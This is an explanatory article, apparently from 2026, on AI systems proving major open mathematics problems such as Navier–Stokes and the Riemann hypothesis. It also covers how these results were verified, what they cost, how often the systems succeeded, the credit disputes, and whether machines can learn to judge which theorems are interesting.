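The number of pairs per point keeps rising, but very slowly, and only on enormous grids. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He proposed that for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, the bound is n^1.01. Disproving the conjecture takes a family of arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs, for some fixed ε above 0 and arbitrarily large n.

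*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that OpenAI came across the disproof while evaluating the model. It lists five later papers that build on the disproof. One of them disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which held that any set of n numbers must have close to n² different sums or close to n² different products. Lean's timeline also records a submission to a project called Lean Eval stating that the conjecture is false.

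### Ten results for about $2,000

*Ten advances* itself presents results from August on problems where, OpenAI says, the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. They include:

- a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which was a central open question in group theory;
- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebraic objects built from them;
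- the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only whole-number point inside it.

An early version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments. People then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each solution. OpenAI puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) misread as the cost of each solution. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't reported how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

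### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. The prize problem is to determine whether a motion that begins smoothly must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest, is acted on by a smooth outside force, and has finite energy throughout.

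The singularity forms in a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin thread. Its speed can become infinite while its energy stays finite. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the speed doubles each time the vortex shrinks to an eighth of its volume. Energy of motion is proportional to volume times speed squared, so each doubling halves the vortex's energy. If the first doubling takes one second, the next half a second, the next a quarter, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two seconds. The hard part is making the fluid do this through its own motion. Several terms in the equations become huge, and they have to cancel so precisely that the remaining outside force is still smooth.

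The official problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements. A and B state that the motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force. C and D state that it can break down under a suitable smooth force. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which resolves the prize problem but doesn't settle whether the motion can break down without an outside force.

People steered the work at several points:

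1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, and gave statements A and B to different groups from C and D.
2. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve an easier problem, the formation of a singularity in a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force. The equations for such a fluid are called the Euler equations.
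3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. They also switched to a newer version of the model when one became available.
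5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The agents generated about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

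### What the October figures count

On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) explains that OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups, which is why some reports describe the collection as 372 results.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results, about 234, as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most of the results didn't come from searching, as Wagner's program did, for a single object that breaks a conjecture.

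Checking was less complete than in August. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results, or about 156, had a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had independently confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, together less than 5% of the collection. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics.

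People seem to have steered the work much less for these results than for Navier–Stokes. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

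### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function, apart from a known series of "trivial" zeros, lies on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is ½. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

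In the summer, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. The model failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a complete proof he had found with Claude.

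The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, summarises what Alpöge disclosed about the argument. The argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar theorem about curves over finite number systems. In outline, that method uses a polynomial that vanishes many times at each point being counted. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at each point, there can be at most ten points.

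Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating such vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that convert functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

Nobody could have read the whole proof in a few days, but volunteers could check it by computer. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, they certified four things:

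- The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it before this proof existed.
- The library compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- The library proves that statement. Two independent tools compared its theorem with a separate copy of Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

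They ran the last of these checks on an inert export, where malicious code in the original files could have no effect. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that one of the independent checkers checked the whole export in 28 minutes.

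The formal statement is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer (−2, −4, −6 and so on). It excludes 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even at 1, the only point where the zeta function has none. The library also proves the corresponding statement for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Alpöge's contribution is hard to separate from Claude's. He directed the work, which by his timeline lasted from 6 October to 16 November. But ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes him as writing, "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. He chose not to publish a version in ordinary language, which came to more than 250,000 pages.

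### What is known about the training

OpenAI has disclosed too little to show how much of this success came from training without human data. The company said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had been in training since 28 August, was still improving, and was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Its announcement has almost nothing else about the training, as a list of the human inputs shows:

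| Human input | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system |
|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | Undisclosed |
| Ratings or answer labels | Undisclosed |
| Problems | Undisclosed for training; people chose the target problems and their variants |
| Rules or checker | Undisclosed for training; Lean for the finished proof |
| Pretraining text | Undisclosed; the agents could also read a stored copy of the internet while they worked |
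| Design and tuning | Undisclosed for training; people redirected the agents and shared ideas between groups |

The most important unknown is how the model learned to write long proofs in ordinary language, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training didn't cover. OpenAI might have trained a second model to grade written proofs, rewarded formal proofs that Lean accepted, or used only problems with short answers and found that the skill carried over to proofs. These options would use very different amounts of human data. A grader might learn from thousands of proofs marked by experts, whereas Lean can check proofs without human marking.

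The Lean proofs don't settle this, because the written arguments came first. In August, the model formalised each argument only after people had prepared the manuscript. In September, formalisation started once the agents had their proof. The agents could run code, so they may have used Lean while working on the proof, but OpenAI doesn't mention it.

OpenAI gave slightly more detail about an earlier set of attempts, on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. It said that its staff passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for "verification, formatting, and style". So one language model helped check another's written proofs during problem-solving, but this isn't evidence that such checks provided the reward in training.

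Thinking time also contributed. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that reasoning models do better on practically any reasoning test when they think longer. One model thinking for years would be too slow, so many agents work at the same time. Brown considers this less efficient than one long line of thought, because no single agent has all the context, and says there is little good science on teams this large.

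The October results suggest that large teams aren't the main reason language models can now solve open problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro amounts to very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes effort used at least 6,500 times as many. Hundreds of other problems evidently didn't need the extra computation, though Navier–Stokes may have.

A model that found a proof once in a billion attempts would almost never succeed from one prompt and a few hours of thinking, so training must have made success on many of these problems fairly likely. The experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Zero make reinforcement learning a strong candidate for much of that improvement, but better pretraining and training on solutions written by experts could also have contributed. A pass@k comparison with the pretrained model would help to separate these explanations, but only OpenAI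 could run it.

### How many problems for each solution?

Most announcements of new results omit the failures, which makes it hard to judge how capable a model is. The October release is the best evidence available, because OpenAI said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9.3% |
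| Full solutions | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

Leech and colleagues point out that 9.3% is well below the 45% that OpenAI had announced, though they still call it "insanely impressive". Differences between the two sets of problems may explain some of the gap, since a success rate depends on who chose the problems and how hard they were. The October results also included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, so the model didn't succeed only on minor questions.

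The failures also raise the time and money spent on each solution. If every unsuccessful attempt also took three hours of ChatGPT Pro, all the attempts together took about 12,000 hours, or 32 for each result and 51 for each full solution. That would still be little time by the standards of mathematical research. The August figure is harder to interpret. Ten solutions for $2,000 come to $200 each, but if the model failed on nine similar problems for every one it solved, the true cost would be $2,000 each.

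Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that six of the prize problems were still open at the time. In one run, OpenAI's agents started on all six and solved one, Navier–Stokes. This success rate is a poor estimate of what they could do on the other five, because the researchers moved agents away from those problems after the Euler proof.

Human choices can also raise an apparent success rate. For some of the First Proof problems, OpenAI's staff picked the best of a few attempts, and in some attempts they asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

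A fixed public list of problems would give better evidence. Epoch AI has assembled 68 open problems with formal statements in Lean, 50 of them from an existing Google collection. Anyone testing a model on the list has to report a score out of 68, and Lean checks the proofs. Epoch AI warns that some formal statements may contain errors, since AI wrote the other 18 and Epoch AI's staff aren't Lean experts. Such a list also includes only problems that are easy to state formally, which leaves out much of mathematics.

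### Do language models only recombine human knowledge?

The mathematical results of 2026 show that a language model can prove something new. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so no model could have copied the proof. Some critics argue that a language model can only rearrange what people have already written. The results refute this claim if it means that a model can't prove anything new.

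A more careful version of the claim is that the theorems are new but the ideas are old. The first Erdős problems that AI systems solved gave this some support, because some mathematicians found the solutions similar to earlier human work. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the mathematician Terence Tao compares those systems to "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test" but doesn't deeply understand the subject.

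The later proofs also build on human work. The Riemann proof adapts Stepanov's method. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to one that Scientific American traces to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most experts had ignored the outside force in the equations because they expected it to make no difference. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might be the key to producing a singularity, which is arguably the most original step in the history of the proof.

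This is the critics' best reply, but human mathematicians also build on earlier methods, and finding the right combination can be most of the work. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five techniques from a list of 1,000, and nearly all of them are useless. Mathematicians had known Stepanov's method for more than 50 years without finding a way to use it on the Riemann hypothesis itself. If what Claude did counts as recombination, then recombination can produce some of the most important theorems in mathematics.

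There is also some evidence of new ideas. Alpöge credits Claude with the step that made Stepanov's method work for whole numbers. Five groups of researchers found something in the unit-distance disproof that they could use elsewhere, which would be surprising if it contained only familiar methods. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in the October papers and expects that mathematicians who understood them could use them elsewhere. The Riemann example is the hardest to assess, because Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and other experts can't easily judge how new the proof's central idea is until somebody can explain the whole proof.

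A cleaner test would be to remove every trace of a method from a model's training text and see whether the model reinvents it. OpenAI reports no such test. Its Navier–Stokes agents could also look up published work during the search, so their success doesn't show how much mathematics the model had retained from training. The results show that a language model can go beyond human knowledge when it starts with a great deal of it, but it remains unknown whether a model could do so with much less.

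### Credit for earlier work

Any estimate of how much people contributed to a proof depends partly on whose work is acknowledged. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, with help from Anthropic's models. By 15 August they had used the approach to produce a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of their progress and then used the same method for Navier–Stokes.

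OpenAI denies having seen Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work before its release. It acknowledges that they were first to solve the forced Euler problem, and points out that its own agents solved the unforced version. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the agents used completely different methods. Even so, OpenAI's announcement mentions Jean Leray's 1934 work but not theirs. With the October release, the company promised to improve the citations in its future papers.

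The dispute also bears on what counts as human data. OpenAI says "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. A company that trains on its users' conversations could take in unpublished ideas without any employee reading them. It would then be hard for anyone, including the company, to tell whether a model had found an idea for itself.

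## Can such systems choose the questions as well as answer them?

Mathematicians, not OpenAI's agents, decided that the Navier–Stokes problem was worth solving. They had cared about it long before the Clay Mathematics Institute put it on a list. A Go program never has to make this choice, because the rules define winning. Mathematicians have to choose their problems, frame definitions and build theories. A system that did all of this by itself would need some way to tell which true statements are worth proving.

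### True, new and worthless

For every whole number n, the number n² + n + 738 is even. This is because n² + n equals n(n + 1), one of two neighbouring numbers is always even, and 738 is even too. Lean would accept this theorem. Replacing 738 with 51,903,266 gives another theorem, which probably nobody has ever written down. A program could print a million new theorems a day this way, but mathematicians would have no interest in any after the first.

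Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, points out that if the only aim were to prove theorems, the work would be trivial to automate. A computer could apply the rules of deduction to the axioms over and over, without regard to what the results mean. It could also pose open problems by conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order.

### Candidates for a reward

To train a system to ask good questions, someone has to turn "worth asking" into a number.

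Most provers that write their own problems judge them by how hard they are for the solver. This rules out n² + n + 738 once the solver has learned the trick, but it lets in other worthless statements. It can be extremely hard to prove that a particular 600-digit number has exactly two prime factors, and hardly anyone would care. Important theorems can also be easy to prove. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. Gangloff (2026) adds in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that difficulty reflects the prover as much as the theorem.

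Another candidate is learning progress, which Cowsik and colleagues used to reward their program generator. But a learner could earn this reward by steadily getting better at adding longer and longer lists of fractions. The reward also depends on the learner, so the same theorem could be valuable to a weak prover and worthless to a strong one.

A system might instead be rewarded for theorems that are useful in later proofs. But some of the most useful facts, such as 1 × n = n, are hardly discoveries, and a theorem's uses come only after the system has decided whether to keep it. *Peano* (2022) describes a system that counted a proof strategy as useful if it would have helped with many past problems. People can often see that a strategy is useful from one example. When Paul Erdős used a probabilistic argument to prove that a certain kind of network exists, most mathematicians needed only that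 proof to recognise a method they could use elsewhere.

Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, start from compression. In learning theory, if two theories explain the data equally well and one takes n fewer bits to write down, the shorter one is preferable by a factor of 2ⁿ, or about a million for a saving of 20 bits. On this view, a good theorem summarises a lot of other mathematics in a short statement. If 100 proofs each contain the same 30-line argument, the repeated argument takes up 3,000 lines. Proving it once as a lemma and citing it in one line per proof takes 130 lines. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, suggest that an agent could rank its new theorems by such savings.

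Compression is the most promising of these measures because it rewards definitions and lemmas as well as theorems. But the result depends on which proofs the system is trying to shorten. The statement "n² + n + m is even whenever m is even" replaces infinitely many of the worthless theorems above, so it greatly compresses a collection of them. The measure works better on human mathematics, but people have already chosen what goes into that collection.

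The remaining option is to use the judgement of a model trained on human mathematics. This is easy to apply to any statement, and it explicitly relies on human taste.

### Rediscovering a textbook

AM, a theory-forming program from 1977, used 243 hand-written rules of thumb to explore elementary set theory and number theory. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues tried to learn a measure of interestingness instead of writing it by hand.

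The FERMAT environment starts with a few concepts and lets a program build on them. Nine rules make new definitions and four make conjectures, which an automated prover then tries to settle. For example, the program might start with the relation "x times z equals y". Applying the rule "there exists a z" turns this into "x divides y". Another rule counts how many numbers divide y, and fixing that count at 2 gives the definition of a prime.

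The number of possible steps grows very quickly, so the program scores each concept to decide what to develop next. A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the scoring rules as short Python programs. The researchers ran each one in FERMAT, kept the best and asked the model to improve on them. In a variant called EvoAbstract, the model also saved useful pieces of code in a library for later programs. A scoring rule earned one point whenever it led to an item on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook. A separate list of 67 items covered a number system with 27 elements.

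The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run:

| Scoring rule | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Prefer concepts that take few steps to build | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Written by GPT-4o in one go (average) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved, without a library | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
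| Evolved, with a library (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolution clearly helped, especially when the system started from arithmetic, but the library made no consistent difference. A model's unaided idea of what is interesting was barely better than chance. The system developed addition, multiplication and divisibility from the smallest starting point, and reached powers and prime numbers when it started from arithmetic.

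The system got little further. The best scoring rules gave equality too high a score, which filled the theory with redundant statements. The system found few of the textbook's conjectures, and by the time it discovered primes, it had so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with primes.

The textbook list is also a large human input. The system earned rewards for reaching concepts that people already considered worth teaching, and the same list was used for training and testing. The scores therefore don't show whether the evolved rules would identify a good concept that isn't in the textbook.

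### Predicting what mathematicians single out

Gangloff asked whether one can tell that a theorem is interesting as soon as it is proved. He used three signs that people had singled out a theorem in Mathlib: contributors marked it as a main result of its file, it appeared on a curated list such as "100 theorems", or it had a name. He measured features of each theorem, such as the length of its proof and how long a chain of earlier results it rests on, and fitted a weight to each feature. For comparison, a language model with 32 billion parameters rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem.

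The scores below are the chance of ranking a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield, so guessing gives 50%:

| Basis for the ranking | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in later proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| All features known at the time of proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
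| Language model, shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Features and language model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

No single measure did as well as the combination, and adding later use to the other features did not improve the results. When the language model was also given the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's knowledge of which theorems people teach and survey.

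Taste in theorems was widely shared. One set of weights kept 91–99% of the predictive signal for all three groups, and separate weights for each subfield did not improve the predictions. Weights fitted to Mathlib also predicted which theorems in Metamath, another formal library, were on the "100 theorems" list almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (76.9% against 77.8%). People tended to single out theorems that had short statements but long proofs and rested on a deep chain of results from several subfields.

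Definitions were much harder to rank. The features placed Mathlib's main definitions above others only 60.9% of the time, and the language model did so 54.9% of the time. Ranking definitions by their later use was more accurate, at 67.7%. The value of a good definition seems to become clear through the theorems it makes possible, which don't exist when someone proposes it. This is a serious obstacle to building theories automatically, since a system would have to keep many definitions until it could tell which were useful.

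The language model also had trouble with close variants. For 1,467 theorems, Gangloff had another model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker statements. After he removed the most trivial ones, the first model picked the original 45% of the time, compared with 26% for random choice.

These results are good evidence that a model can learn a lot about mathematical taste, but they come from theorems people had already thought worth putting in a library. Almost none of those theorems resemble n² + n + 738. The experiment also didn't train a proposer to earn a high score. A proposer rewarded for long proofs and short statements would probably find uninteresting statements that fit this pattern, much as the SGS proposer exploited difficulty when it had no guide.

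### Conjectures from machines

A system that produces more theorems isn't necessarily more likely to find a good one. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) compares two methods by whether they rediscover a particular published theorem. One averaged 328 theorems per run and never found it in 20 runs. The other, which let the model learn from its earlier proofs, averaged 106 per run and found it in five of 20 runs. If both methods were equally likely to find the theorem, there would be about a 2% chance that all five successes came from the second.

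In 2026, several groups built agents that propose research conjectures. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that develops each conjecture together with a mechanism, an account of why it might be true. They argue that finding a valid mechanism can be progress even if the conjecture stays open. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) uses AI referees, each with a budget of $3.50, to search the literature and reject conjectures that are false, known, easy or routine variations.

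Such a referee can remove bad conjectures, but a conjecture can pass all four tests and still be uninteresting. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), which describes another conjecture-writing agent, acknowledges that judging novelty and significance often still requires a person. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) notes that most tests of automated research measure qualities such as novelty and execution, but not taste in problems.

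A stronger test is whether mathematicians work on a machine's questions. The clearest cases of mathematicians building on AI work in 2026 involve proofs, such as the five papers that followed the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which Erdős posed. Comparable cases in which the model supplied the question or the definition are much harder to find.

### The Fields Medallists and their critics

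On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026).

The declaration accepts that language models can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but objects that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a famous problem was usually solved with new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies racing to settle one statement after another will skip this work, and that ideas nobody has absorbed will never become part of mathematics.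 More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of this and gives an example from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6. He never proved the theorem, but the attempt helped him understand such sequences much better when he met them again in class, which reading a machine's finished proof wouldn't have done.

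Gowers didn't sign, because he thinks mathematicians have different aims. Some want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, and others the reverse. He doesn't want to call either temperament wrong. If he is right, a single reward for good mathematics would have to favour some mathematicians' aims over others'.

Other replies question whether understanding is beyond machines, or whether it has to come before proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that understanding can follow a machine's proof, as it has followed long human proofs that no individual could fully absorb. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't digested. In the other response, Levent Doğan asks why AI should become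 extremely good at proving theorems and stay weak at everything else. He also finds it odd to blame machines for producing papers efficiently when universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing them.

Litt thinks current systems are arguably worse than people at building theories and asking questions, but warns against reorganising the profession around weaknesses that may soon disappear. He argues that even if a machine had good taste and produced beautiful explanations, people would still have to learn mathematics to understand it.

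### Could training supply taste?

Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value people give them. A machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*", so taste is not a skill in which AI might overtake people. If someone invented a cheap way to make gold, its price would fall, and nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. Mathematicians may likewise value proofs differently once proofs are easy to produce.

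This is a convincing argument about who has the authority to decide, but it doesn't limit what a model can learn. A model could predict mathematicians' choices very accurately without having any say in them. Gowers's research group had hoped to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and language models now do this without those insights. Models may be able to learn taste in the same way, and Gangloff's results suggest that they can already learn part of it.

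A model that learns in this way still relies on human data, namely the theorems people chose to name, list and teach. A system that started from axioms alone would have no such data. It could develop its own preferences, such as for whatever shortens its proofs, but people might not share them; the hardest conjectures Minimo produced were mostly just long.

Such systems could need much less human judgement. People might choose a goal once, such as proving a fixed list of hard theorems or predicting the results of physics experiments, and reward the system for definitions and lemmas that help to reach it. The system could then work out which intermediate questions are worth asking. AlphaZero's designers made a similar choice when they picked Go, but the rules of Go already defined exactly what counts as a win. Nobody has yet written an equally complete rule for good mathematics, so for now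 people still have to judge which mathematics is good.
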